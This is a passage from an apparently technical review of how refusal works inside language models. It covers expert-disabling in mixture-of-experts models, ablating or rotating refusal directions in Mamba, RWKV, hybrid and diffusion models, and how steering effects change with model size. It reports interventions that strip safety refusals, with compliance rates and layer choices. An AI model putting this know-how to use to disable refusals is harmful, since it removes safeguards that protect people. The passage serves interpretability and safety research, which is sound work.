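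Because these counts depend on the sample of prompts, the researchers drew several samples and kept only the experts that made the list in all of them. Disabling the resulting control group of 2 to 12 experts lowered refusal of plain harmful requests by about 20 percentage points in each of the four models tested, to between 51% and 72%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the control group had 12 experts with repeated sampling and 15 without it. Disabling the 12 lowered refusal by 22 points, while disabling the 15 lowered it by only 7. This comparison shows how much the list of "safety experts" depends on the way researchers count.

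*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines safety-critical experts differently, as those the model uses more in successful jailbreaks than in refused versions of the same requests. *SAFEx*'s control group contains experts that drop off the list under jailbreaks, so the two definitions select experts whose use changes in opposite directions. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) found that Mixtral used mostly the same experts for harmful and harmless prompts. That study had only ten prompts of each kind, but its finding agrees with Marbut and colleagues, who saw less sign of safety experts in Mixtral than in the other two models.

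Marbut and colleagues tested whether routing counts identify useful experts. They recorded how often each expert ranked first in its layer over the last five tokens of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. A few experts in GPT-OSS and OLMoE ranked first much more often on one set than on the other. But the size of this difference hardly predicted how well an expert's direction suppressed refusal, with rank correlations between −0.35 and 0.32 across the nine settings.

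They also compared experts with large routing differences against randomly chosen experts without them. In GPT-OSS, directions from the experts with large differences worked better, with average compliance of 19% to 32%, compared with 10% to 13% for the random experts. In Mixtral and OLMoE, these directions had no significant advantage in any setting. With the brief system prompt, directions from Mixtral's random experts did considerably better, with 21% compliance against 4%.

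One reason may be that ranking first means little in GPT-OSS. Its four chosen experts together hold about 15% of the routing weight, compared with 12.5% if the weight were split evenly among all 32 experts. The top expert has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so a tiny change in the scores can reorder them.

Routing also depends more on the topic of a request than on the model's response to it. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) gave three models a refusal and a compliant reply to the same harmful request and compared the routing. Routing differed less between these two replies than between refusals of different requests. The distance between routing patterns was 0.10 for harmful and harmless requests on matched topics, compared with about 0.23 for randomly paired requests, on a scale where zero means identical routing. Expert 1 in the toy model is an extreme case of this.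 Marbut and colleagues took their prompts from the collections in the thirteen-model study, where harmful and harmless requests differ in topic, so some of the routing differences they measured probably reflect topic.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring different things. Marbut and colleagues counted experts while the model read the end of the prompt, whereas *SAFEx* also counted them while the model wrote its reply. Wang and colleagues found that prompts with different meanings can use nearly the same experts while the model reads them but different ones once it starts to write. Counts made on the prompt could therefore miss experts that matter for writing refusals. Marbut and colleagues similarly suggest that their counts may find experts that detect harm, while the most effective directions come from experts that shape the response.

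Disabling an expert tests whether the model needs that expert's output to refuse, whereas subtracting a direction estimated from an expert tests whether that direction can change refusal, regardless of what the expert normally does. Because every expert had to process every prompt, even one that the router never chooses for harmful requests could supply an effective direction. The 78% figure therefore doesn't mean that one expert produces 78% of a model's refusals.

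Whether refusal is concentrated in a few experts is disputed. The published version of *SAFEx* concludes that safety behaviour is "highly concentrated" because 12 experts out of 6,144 had such a large effect. But most refusals survived, which suggests that many other parts of the model support them. Comparing 12 with 6,144 also overstates the concentration, because each token uses only 384 experts (8 in each of 48 layers) and *SAFEx* selected its 12 from the most heavily used. If the router chose all 12 for a token, they would make up about 3% of the experts processing it, not 0.2%.

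*SAFEx* also reports no comparison with randomly chosen experts for refusal, so the drop in refusal could partly reflect the loss of any heavily used expert. It made that comparison only for detection, where probes trained on the detection group's outputs recognised harmful prompts better. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) studied removing experts to save memory. Removing two experts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 1,664 that the router can choose from, left average accuracy on nine ordinary tasks about 9 points lower than removing two others from the same layers. Removing one prominent expert from OLMoE had no measurable effect. An expert can thus matter greatly for reasons unrelated to safety, and this varies by model.

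Evidence from further training suggests that routing does affect refusal, though perhaps not independently of the residual stream. Liang and colleagues gave models ordinary safety training and then restored the original routing, and the safety gains collapsed. Some of the improvement had evidently come from sending harmful requests to different experts. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) reports that the routing of harmful prompts drifts when a model trains on new data, even harmless data, and that this drift goes together with a loss of safety. But the router's scores are a linear function of the token's vector, so two tokens' scores differ by

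gᵢ − gⱼ = P(hᵢ − hⱼ)

Any training that changes how the residual stream represents harmful requests is therefore likely to change their routing too. The routing drift may accompany the loss of refusals without causing it.

These results best fit an account in which the residual stream carries a refusal signal that many experts can read and strengthen, some more than others. How much a single expert contributes seems to depend on the model, since GPT-OSS was the only one of the three in which routing differences helped to find effective directions. A direct test would disable the experts with the largest routing differences, disable experts from the same layers that are used equally often as a control, and measure how much each change weakens both the refusal direction and the refusals. Both kinds of experiment would also need to use the same models, since Mixtral is currently the only one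 for which both studies report refusal results.

### What carries over from dense models

As in dense models, subtracting a single direction at one layer sharply raised compliance in each of these three models. They come from three developers not represented in the thirteen-model study. The chosen layers were between about half and two-thirds of the way through the models, within the range found in dense ones. Marbut and colleagues didn't report whether adding the direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, or how a random vector of the same size affects compliance.

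The long system prompt gave less protection than it had in Llama-2. After steering, compliance under the prompt was 77% or higher in all three models, compared with 23% or lower in Llama-2 after ablation. In this respect, the mixture-of-experts models resemble Qwen more than Llama-2, though the two studies used different interventions and judges.

Testing for a refusal direction is harder in mixture-of-experts models. Zhang and colleagues report that steering methods developed for dense models often failed on Mixtral because they disturbed its routing, although Marbut and colleagues' whole-layer direction worked well on the same model. A failed steering attempt is therefore weaker evidence against a refusal direction in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one.

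There is also little evidence on whether the mixture-of-experts design itself makes refusal more fragile. *SAFEx* reports that jailbreaks lowered refusal by 48 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 28 in the dense Qwen3 32B, and attributes the difference to the architecture. But the two models also come from separate pretraining runs, and Chang and colleagues found that this alone can change how often a model complies. The dense model also uses about ten times as many parameters for each token.

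The GPT-OSS results may not describe how the model refuses in normal use. Marbut and colleagues ran a compressed version and made it skip its written reasoning, which Reblitz-Richardson found can cause or prevent a refusal. All three models are small or medium-sized. Marbut and colleagues expect their findings to extend to the largest mixture-of-experts models, but they base this on dense models, where steering has worked across sizes.

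## State-space, recurrent, hybrid and diffusion models

Some newer designs remove most or all of the attention, which could matter more for refusal than replacing the MLP, as mixture-of-experts models do. In the one model where Arditi and colleagues traced the origin of the refusal direction, attention heads produced much of it by carrying information from the user's request to the closing tokens of the chat template. A model without attention has to move that information another way, so studying one can help test whether the refusal direction depends on attention.

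### How the designs differ

In a transformer, each token can look back at every earlier token directly. A state-space model, such as Falcon-Mamba 7B, instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it as each token arrives. In a Mamba layer, the update is

hₜ = exp(ΔₜA) hₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ

and the layer's output is

yₜ = Cₜhₜ + Dxₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input for the current token, hₜ is the state, and yₜ is the output that the layer adds to the residual stream. A and D are fixed after training, while the model computes Bₜ, Cₜ and the step size Δₜ for each token. The step size controls how much of the old state the layer keeps. Suppose the state is a single number, with A = −1 and B = 1. A step size of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old state and adds a tenth of the input, while a step size of 3 keeps only 5%, so the new token almost replaces the old state.

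RWKV-6, a recurrent model, also carries a state from token to token. Each of its layers has a "time-mix" part, which combines the current token with earlier ones, and a "channel-mix" part, which acts roughly like an MLP. Zamba2 7B is a hybrid model with 81 layers. Most of them use a Mamba design, and 13 also have attention, with two sets of attention weights shared among them.

Masked diffusion models are transformers with attention, but instead of writing from left to right like ordinary chat models, they start with a row of blank (masked) tokens and fill them in over many "denoising" steps. Each token can attend to the tokens on both sides of it. Researchers can therefore use these models to test whether refusal depends on writing one word after another, but not whether it depends on attention.

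All of these designs have a residual stream, so researchers can compute a difference-in-means direction and test it by ablating and adding it, as they do in ordinary transformers.

### Reading harm without attention

Bosco and Srinivasan studied Falcon-Mamba in most detail, with Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B as reference transformers. They first trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. To stop the probes from relying on wording, they paired harmful and harmless prompts that shared a template and described actions of similar length. A probe given only surface features scored 0.54 on these pairs, near the chance level of 0.5. Probes on Falcon-Mamba's activations scored 0.99 at the layer output and 0.95 at the step size Δ, but only 0.79 at B and 0.78 at C.

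A probe's success at Δ doesn't show that the model uses Δ to refuse. When the researchers replaced Δ with a constant, a probe at the layer output still detected harm perfectly, and the refusal rate on 24 prompts hardly changed, going from 91.7% to 95.8%.

Two further results show that a model can recognise harm without refusing. Probes detected harm at Δ in five base Mamba models of 130 million to 7 billion parameters, scoring 0.89 to 0.99, although base models rarely refuse. In Codestral-Mamba, a code-writing model that rarely refuses harmful requests, a probe scored 1.00, but adding the direction never produced refusals at any strength that left the text coherent. Pretraining alone can evidently give a state-space model a harm signal that probes can detect, but safety training has to connect that signal to refusal.

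Bosco and Srinivasan trained a harm probe on Llama-3.1 and used rotations to transfer it to Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2, where it scored 1.00 in all three. With rotations fitted on mismatched prompts, it scored 0.33, 0.43 and 0.52, respectively. A rotation is a stricter test than a flexible map, but they fitted theirs on harmful and harmless prompts, which makes some success likely whatever the models are like (see the section on transfer). Even without that problem, the result would show only that the models represent harm in corresponding ways, which base models may also do, and not that they refuse in corresponding ways.

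A smaller experiment gives better evidence of correspondence. The researchers used between 4 and 64 labelled prompts to make two harm directions for Falcon-Mamba. One was the ordinary difference-in-means. For the other, they fitted a linear map on the same prompts and applied it to a direction estimated in Llama-3.1 from many more labels. They then scored both directions on a category of harm absent from the labelled prompts. With 64 labels, the mapped direction scored 0.92 and the ordinary one 0.87. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the mapped direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the ordinary one 62.8%.

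Both directions are in effect weighted sums of Falcon-Mamba's activations on the same few prompts, but the mapped direction takes its weights from Llama-3.1. Those weights worked better on an unseen kind of harm, so the two models probably arrange kinds of harm in somewhat similar ways. The gain was only 0.03 to 0.05 on average, though it appeared in seven of the eight categories with 64 labels.

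### Removing the direction

Bosco and Srinivasan next took Llama-3.1's refusal direction, rotated it into each of the other models, and suppressed it there. The table shows the share of plain harmful requests that each model answered, as judged by Llama Guard 3. As a control, they removed any refusal component from a random direction and sent it through the same map.

| Model and place of intervention | Compliance, unmodified | After removing the rotated direction | After removing a random direction |
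|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, layer output | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, time-mix output | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In both Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6, the rotated direction was almost identical to the target's own difference-in-means direction, for the reasons given in the section on transfer. The table is therefore most useful as an ordinary ablation test of each model, which supports the existence claim. Effect sizes aren't comparable between rows because the researchers tuned the intervention strength separately for each model.

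Falcon-Mamba is the clearest case because removing a random direction had no effect. Removing the model's own refusal direction produced 41.5% compliance, and removing a direction rotated from Mistral produced 45.0%. In Falcon3-Mamba, from the same developer, removing the model's own direction raised compliance from 0% to 42.0%. These figures are lower than the 53% to 80% that Wollschläger and colleagues measured in seven transformers, though the prompts and judges differed.

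In RWKV-6, the judge, Llama Guard, counted a third of the requests as answered with the random direction alone, but the gap between the rotated and random directions depends on the scoring method. A word list put compliance at 28.3% for the rotated direction and 0.7% for the random one. Many replies opened with an apology and then either answered the request or fell into repetition. The word list counted these as refusals, while Llama Guard also took into account the text after the apology. Two human raters put compliance at 60.7% of 28 replies for the rotated direction and 5.9% of 17 for the random one. These labels suggest that the effect is more specific to the rotated direction than the table implies, but one reply out of 17 is compatible with a true rate of up to 25%.

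In Zamba2, the large effect at the Mamba output is partly due to the strength of the intervention, since about one reply in nine was incoherent at that setting. At a lower strength, every reply was coherent and compliance was 60.0% for the rotated direction and 5.0% for the random one, so the effect is still large and specific. At a higher strength, the random direction reached 85.0% compliance when scored with a word list, but most of its replies were broken text, which this method counts as compliance. At the attention output, the confidence intervals for the two directions overlap, so the small effect could be due to chance.

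Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that refusal in Zamba2 depends more on the Mamba layers because there are more of them. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts, relative to each layer's typical activations, was about 0.28 at an attention output and 0.37 at a Mamba output. Multiplying by the number of layers gives about 3.6 for the 13 attention layers and 25 for the 68 Mamba layers in their count. They call this a candidate explanation because they didn't test it by intervening on the signal.

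The rotation results cover only transfers from Llama-3.1 and Mistral into the other models. When the researchers rotated Falcon-Mamba's direction into Mistral and removed it, the judge counted 92.5% of replies as compliant, but only 3.0% of them were coherent, so the researchers discarded the result. A more flexible linear map did transfer a direction from Falcon-Mamba into both transformers, but this is weaker evidence than a rotation would give.

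### Adding the direction

The same study also tests whether the refusal direction is sufficient to cause refusal, although it presents the result as a drawback of a defence. It added each model's own refusal direction to every prompt, including safe requests worded to sound harmful, and counted how many of the safe ones were refused.

| Model and place of intervention | Safe prompts refused, unmodified | Safe prompts refused after addition |
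|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, layer output | 12% | 86% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 11% | 63% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 11% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, attention output | 10% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B, attention output | 11% | 69% |

Adding the direction caused refusals in the state-space model and the hybrid about as reliably as in the two transformers. In Zamba2, the attention output was the best place to add the direction but the worst place to remove it. The toy "or" model in the first section behaves the same way. A strong enough signal from either kind of layer causes a refusal, so the Mamba layers can still cause one after the attention layers' signal is removed.

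The evidence from addition is weaker for RWKV-6. When the researchers tested addition on 40 jailbreak prompts, the success rate in their main comparison fell from 47.5% to 27.5%, but the intervals around those rates overlap.

The induced refusals can also be shallow. In Falcon-Mamba, adding the direction reduced the success rate of one kind of jailbreak from 98.0% to 5.0% when replies were 64 tokens long. With 256-token replies, no strength the researchers tried both prevented the jailbreak and kept the text coherent. Some replies to role-play jailbreaks opened with a disclaimer and then answered the request.

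### Where to estimate the direction

Bosco and Srinivasan's most distinctive claim is that researchers must estimate the refusal direction at the write site, where a layer's new output appears before the layer adds it to the residual stream, and that it doesn't matter where they apply the direction. To test this, they varied where they estimated and applied the direction while keeping the size of the push constant. The table shows how often jailbreak prompts succeeded after they added the direction, so a low figure means that the direction caused refusals.

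| Direction estimated at | Direction added at | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write site | Write site | 6% | 15% |
| Write site | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The first two rows had to match in Falcon-Mamba because a Mamba layer adds only one output to the residual stream. Adding a vector to that output or to the stream just afterwards gives the same sum, as the paper acknowledges. In a transformer layer, the results can differ because the MLP reads the attention output before the layer ends. The confidence intervals for the two Mistral figures overlap at the strength shown, but the results could differ in either direction at other strengths.

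The third row is more informative, and the structure of the residual stream suggests an explanation. The stream is a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If dₖ is the difference-in-means of the k-th output, and d₀ that of the starting vectors, the difference-in-means in the stream after *n* outputs is

r = d₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

An estimate from the stream therefore includes everything that earlier layers wrote about the two sets of prompts, including differences in topic and wording. Suppose that earlier layers contribute (10, 0) and the latest layer contributes (0, 2), where the first number records the topic and the second triggers refusal. The write-site estimate is then (0, 2) and the stream estimate is (10, 2). A push of length 2 along the write-site estimate raises the refusal number by 2, but along the stream estimate it raises it by only 0.4 and shifts the topic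 number by almost 2. Raising the refusal number by 2 along the stream estimate would shift the topic number by 10, which may be enough to make the text incoherent.

A side experiment fits this explanation. The researchers compared the shift in activations caused by a role-play jailbreak with the refusal direction. In Llama-3.1 and Mistral, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.52 to 0.76 in the residual stream but −0.11 to 0.17 at the attention outputs. The residual-stream estimates evidently had something in common that the attention-output estimates lacked.

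However, most transformer studies estimate the direction in the residual stream, and their directions do cause refusals. Arditi and colleagues estimated it there in all thirteen of their models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses the same kind of estimate, as does *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), which examines refusal in models that write out a chain of thought. When Son and colleagues added such directions while their models processed prompts they would otherwise have answered, refusals generally rose, greatly in Llama, moderately in Qwen and less in Gemma.

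Differences in method could reconcile these results with the table. One is the choice of tokens. Arditi and colleagues use the closing tokens of the chat template, where the model has read the whole request and activations vary in few dimensions. Going by their definitions, Bosco and Srinivasan pool activations over the prompt, which probably lets in more of its topic and wording. Another difference is how candidates were selected. Arditi and colleagues discarded any that failed to cause refusals or that changed the model's behaviour on harmless prompts too much. A stream estimate like the one in the table would have failed those checks.

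The third difference is the strength of the push. When Bosco and Srinivasan tried gentler pushes along a stream-estimated direction, jailbreak success in Llama-3.1 fell from 27.5% to 7.5%, and every reply was coherent. The gentlest pushes had much less effect in Mistral and Falcon-Mamba. This evidence supports a narrower claim than the one they make: under their procedure, write-site estimates tolerate a wider range of strengths.

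Results on RWKV-6 contradict the other half of the claim, that the place of application doesn't matter. A direction estimated at the time-mix output changed refusals when the researchers added it there, but not when they added it to the residual stream. In another test, adding a vector four times as long as the stream's typical activation left the success rate at exactly 47.5%, and the text stayed coherent. Such a large change would normally disrupt any model. This direction may have no effect in RWKV-6's residual stream, as the paper concludes, but an intervention that never reached the model's computation would give the same result.

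The write site can also be a component that processes each token separately. Adding a direction estimated at the MLP output worked in both transformers. In Falcon-Mamba, adding a direction estimated at the Dxₜ term, which carries nothing from earlier tokens, also worked, but it raised refusals of safe prompts from 13.3% to 43.3%. Attention or a recurrent state must still bring the content of the request together before these components can write a usable refusal signal.

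### Masked diffusion models

*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* applied the method of the thirteen-model study to three diffusion models with about 8 billion parameters. The researchers estimated a direction in the residual stream from one pass over each prompt, before any denoising. They ablated it at every layer, token and denoising step while the model generated its reply. The table shows the results on the 100 JailbreakBench requests.

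| Model | Replies with a refusal phrase, unmodified | After ablation | Replies judged safe, unmodified | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 97% | 0% | 99% | 16% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 98% | 7% | 100% | 19% |
| MMaDA 8B | 26% | 16% | 50% | 31% |

The two LLaDA models behaved much like the ordinary transformers. Their effective directions came from similar layers and tokens, as expected, since LLaDA 1.5 is a further-trained version of LLaDA 8B. MMaDA refused few requests even without intervention, and its effective directions weren't concentrated at particular layers and tokens, so it supports the result only weakly. The main experiments remove the direction and compare the outcome with that of jailbreak prompts. They don't add the direction to harmless prompts or remove a random direction, so they show that refusal depends on the direction in these models, but not that the direction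 is sufficient to cause refusal.

Diffusion models differ from ordinary chat models in where a refusal direction can be found. Directions taken from template tokens before the user's request worked about as well as those taken after it. In LLaDA 8B, they left 4% of replies with a refusal phrase and 19% judged safe. In an ordinary chat model, tokens attend only to earlier ones, so the tokens before the request would have the same activations for every prompt and their difference-in-means would be zero.

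In LLaDA 8B, ablating the direction only in the early denoising steps produced most of the effect, and the first step accounted for much of it. Ablating it only in the last few steps had little effect. Intervening on the prompt's tokens also had more effect than intervening on the reply's tokens. The early steps seem to determine whether the model refuses, even though it doesn't start its reply by generating a first word.

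The direction also worked across languages. A direction from English prompts reduced refusal phrases on Chinese prompts from 97% to 1%, and one from Chinese prompts reduced them on English prompts from 86% to 3%. But the unmodified rates listed for Chinese prompts, 97% with a refusal phrase and 99% safe, are exactly those given elsewhere for English prompts, so the paper may have swapped its two baselines. Its list of refusal phrases is entirely in English, which makes the count for Chinese prompts hard to interpret. The classifier's safety scores, which fell to 31% and 9%, are better evidence.

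The direction from LLaDA 8B had no effect in Llama-3 8B, an ordinary transformer, but the researchers did not fit a map between the two models. Transferring the direction through a rotation fitted on ordinary text would be a fairer test, and so would transferring a direction from an ordinary model into a diffusion model.

### How far a few preprints can go

Almost all the evidence for models without attention comes from one preprint, by Bosco and Srinivasan. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously transferred a refusal direction from a transformer to a pure state-space model. The earlier studies of such models that they cite cover general steering, attacks and interpretability, but don't include the same refusal tests.

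Their models come from few developers. The two Falcon models share a developer, and RWKV-6 and Zamba2 7B are each the only safety-trained model of their kind and size in the study. The effect was much weaker in a smaller Zamba2 with 2.7 billion parameters, where adding the direction at the Mamba output reduced jailbreak success only from 98.3% to 81.7%. If each developer counts as one test, the three successes give a 95% lower bound of 37% on the share of such models with a working refusal direction, by the formula in the section on comparisons. Each architecture has only one developer, so the bound for any one architecture is 5%.

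Those figures are enough to reject the idea that a refusal direction requires attention, because Falcon-Mamba is a fairly convincing counterexample. They don't show that state-space or recurrent models usually have such a direction, or that larger ones do. They also can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training. Developers may have trained these models on refusals much like those used for transformers, and the data alone could produce a similar direction. An experiment like Chang and colleagues', with a transformer and a Mamba model of the same size given the same pretraining text and safety training, could isolate the effect of architecture.

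## Model size and heavier training

Most experiments on refusal use the smaller models in a family because they need less computing power. The results carry over to larger models only if refusal works the same way in them. A larger model might spread refusal over more directions, or its extra layers might dilute a change to its activations. Arditi and colleagues found a working refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but in the study of 24 edited models, the larger ones were generally less susceptible. The models in both studies also differed in data, design and safety training, so neither study isolates the effect of size.

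### Steering Llama 2 at three sizes

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2 Chat using multiple-choice questions. Each question contained a harmful request and two possible answers, one that refused and one that complied. For example, a request for help with stealing money came with a polite refusal and an offer of tips.

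To estimate a refusal direction, the researchers subtracted the activations for the complying answer from those for the refusing answer and averaged over many questions. They then added or subtracted this vector at one layer at a time and measured how often the model picked the refusing answer. The largest change at any layer shrank as the models grew. They summarise the trend with a fitted curve, where x is the size in billions of parameters and y is the peak effect:

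y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

The curve gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. It has three adjustable numbers and the study covers three model sizes, so a close fit is not evidence that the effect follows an exponential law. For a 1B model, the curve gives 1.66, which is impossible if y is a change in probability.

Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it is added. But nearly all of the decline on the curve occurs between 7B and 13B, where Llama 2 gains only eight layers (from 32 to 40). The effect hardly changes between 13B and 70B, where the model gains another 40. If extra layers were the cause, the larger drop should come between 13B and 70B.

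Steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it at all three sizes. Ali and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which had already pushed the chat models close to maximum refusal. If a model picks the refusing answer 90% of the time, steering can add at most 10 percentage points but remove up to 90. Other behaviours also show asymmetry. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of many behaviours, cites earlier work in which models were often easier to steer one way than the other, and in which larger models were not necessarily more steerable.

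The multiple-choice format is also a poor guide to ordinary refusals, as the section on transfer explains.

### Equal coefficients make unequal interventions

Ali and colleagues set the length of each vector from the differences between the paired activations, not from the length of the activations it was added to. A vector of the same length can therefore be a large change in one model and a small one in another.

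Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering* that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 rescale each residual stream activation to a standard length before every attention and MLP step. Each step therefore receives only the activation's direction, so the effect of an added vector depends on its length relative to the activation.

In two toy models, one small and one large, each token is a vector of two numbers, the first of which is the refusal signal. Each model rescales the vector to length one and refuses if the first number then exceeds 0.2. Harmless prompts average (0, 40) in the small model and (0, 160) in the large one.

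| Length of the added refusal vector | Small model, signal after rescaling | Large model, signal after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in both models | 0.24, so it refuses | 0.06, so it answers |
| A quarter of the activation's length (10 and 40) | 0.24, so it refuses | 0.24, so it refuses |

The models have the same refusal rule and the same threshold. With equal coefficients, the large model seems harder to steer, but the difference disappears when the steering vector is scaled in proportion to each model's activations.

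Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured this problem in real models in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* They tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and steered them towards concepts such as Paris, not refusal. In the Qwen3 family, adding the unscaled vector with the same coefficient moved the activation by 12% to 27% of its length, depending on the model. Neither the activation length nor the vector length changed steadily with model size, so researchers can't correct for the problem by assuming that larger models have longer activations.

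Activation norms also grow from layer to layer. Vu and Nguyen observed this in Qwen 2.5 7B and concluded that it makes steering coefficients brittle, because a value that works at one layer can be too weak or too strong at another.

### A scaling law that depended on the method

With a common steering recipe, Wu and colleagues found that the effect of steering appeared to grow steadily from the 0.6B Qwen3 model to the 14B one, the opposite of the Llama 2 trend. When they instead fixed the layer and relative strength by hand, steering appeared to collapse with size. The share of concepts that passed their checks was 50% and 88% in the two smallest models, and 25%, 50% and 25% in the others.

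Wu and colleagues then chose the layer and strength using some of the concepts and tested those settings on the rest, with each vector scaled to the activations. The pass rates became 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%, and the average effect was positive at every size. The average effect was about 12 overall and grew by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73). They therefore report no detectable trend, but they don't claim that size makes no difference.

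Even that interval probably understates the uncertainty about the effect of size. It comes from resampling the 24 concepts, so it reflects how much the slope depends on the choice of concepts, but not how much it depends on the choice of models, of which there are only five. A regression on the five model averages gives almost the same slope, with an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3. The data are therefore compatible with an effect that grows or shrinks by about a third of its average with every doubling of model size.

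The apparent scaling law depended on the combination of unscaled vectors, a fixed layer and strength, and a measure based only on the first word of the reply, and it disappeared when any one of the three was corrected. Unequal units alone did not create it. When Wu and colleagues kept their stricter measure of the effect but returned to unscaled vectors and a fixed layer, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62.

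Wu and colleagues argue that unscaled vectors can produce a false decline as easily as a false rise, so the Llama 2 decline may not reflect model size. But they didn't repeat the refusal test with corrected units, and their Qwen3 models were base models, which seldom refuse. We still don't know whether refusal steering works equally well at every size.

Vu and Nguyen's results on refusal are consistent with the audit. They tuned the steering strength separately for each model and measured compliance on 104 harmful requests with HarmBench's classifier. After they subtracted the refusal direction, Qwen 2.5 3B complied with 66% of the requests, the 7B model with 88% and the 14B model with 72%, so the effect didn't decline steadily with size.

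Directional ablation in the same models gave 20%, 39% and 3%. The low figure for the 14B model may reflect the choice of direction rather than resistance to ablation. Vu and Nguyen chose their direction for its similarity to the directions at other layers, not for its effect on refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a different direction in Qwen 2.5 14B and got more than 50% compliance.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compares sizes more cleanly, although it too concerns concepts other than refusal. Billa tested five Pythia base models, which share their training text and range from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 in the smallest model to 9 of 23 in the largest, with no further gain between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The average change in the probability of the target word roughly tripled, from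 1.1 to 3.7 points. These vectors were also unscaled, so some of the increase could come from unequal interventions.

### Does refusal take up more dimensions in larger models?

A model with many refusal directions may be easy or hard to disrupt, depending on how researchers count them. Wollschläger and colleagues counted perpendicular directions that each stop refusals when ablated alone. A model with many of these is easy to disrupt, because ablating any one of them is enough. Other researchers count how many directions they must ablate together to stop refusals, so a model with a high count is hard to disrupt.

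Wollschläger and colleagues compared cones in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5B to 14B. At every size, some directions in the cone became much less effective as the cone gained dimensions, but more slowly in the larger models. The researchers suggest that larger models have more room for separate directions, since the 14B model represents each token with 5,120 numbers and the 1.5B model uses 1,536.

A simpler explanation could be that larger Qwen models have larger cones because harmful prompts clear their refusal threshold by a smaller margin, not because refusal has more parts. Suppose a toy model refuses when the sum of five numbers exceeds a threshold, and each number is 4 on harmful prompts, so the sum is 20. Ablating one number lowers the sum to 16. If the threshold is 17, ablating any one of the numbers stops the refusal, and a search will find a five-dimensional cone. If the threshold is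 10, the model still refuses after any one number is ablated, although refusal has five parts in both cases.

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026), a workshop paper, measures how many directions must be removed together to stop a model from refusing. It covers four Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and Qwen 2.5 7B, which doesn't. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests with one direction found by difference-in-means removed, or with one, three or five directions found by Winninger's method removed.

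| Model | Unmodified | Difference-in-means, one direction | Winninger's method, one | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |

In the Qwen3 models, removing one direction became less effective as model size increased, and removing several recovered much of the effect at 8B. Removing up to ten random directions didn't change refusal in the 8B and 14B models, so general damage to the model doesn't fully explain the recovery at 8B. In the 1.7B model, however, removing random directions raised compliance from 22% to 45%.

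This is the best published evidence that larger models spread refusal over more directions, but several other results suggest that size alone does not determine this. Removing one direction found by difference-in-means gave 65% compliance in Qwen 2.5 7B and 7% in Qwen3 8B, though the models are nearly the same size. The change of generation had a larger effect than the increase from 4B to 8B within Qwen3. Removing a single direction also eliminated most refusals in Young's test of Qwen3.8 27B, which is larger than any model in the table, and Hadetskyi and colleagues' narrow edit greatly reduced refusals in Qwen3 8B.

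Winninger's method may also have missed the best directions in the larger models. It chose the layers where a classifier could best separate harmful from harmless prompts, but intervening at those layers doesn't always change refusal. In the 14B model, most refusals remained even with five directions. Either refusal in that model needs more than five directions, or the search picked the wrong layers.

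Adding the directions gave much weaker evidence of several mechanisms. In Qwen3 8B, adding the main direction made the model refuse harmless prompts. The next one caused some refusals before the text became incoherent, and the rest had little or no effect. Winninger can't tell whether this reflects an implementation error or something real about refusal. He names how refusal is measured as the paper's main weakness, because changing the instructions to a judge model can change the score.

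Counting distinct vectors can also overstate the number of mechanisms, as the eleven category directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* showed. If Alibaba trained its larger models on more varied refusals, the experiment by Labunets suggests that this alone could spread their refusals over more directions.

### Refusal style at different sizes

Researchers can also compare models of different sizes by their replies, without access to the activations. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified each refusal by features such as apologies, moral criticism and offers of other help. They averaged the differences in how often each feature appeared.

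| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 2.4 points |
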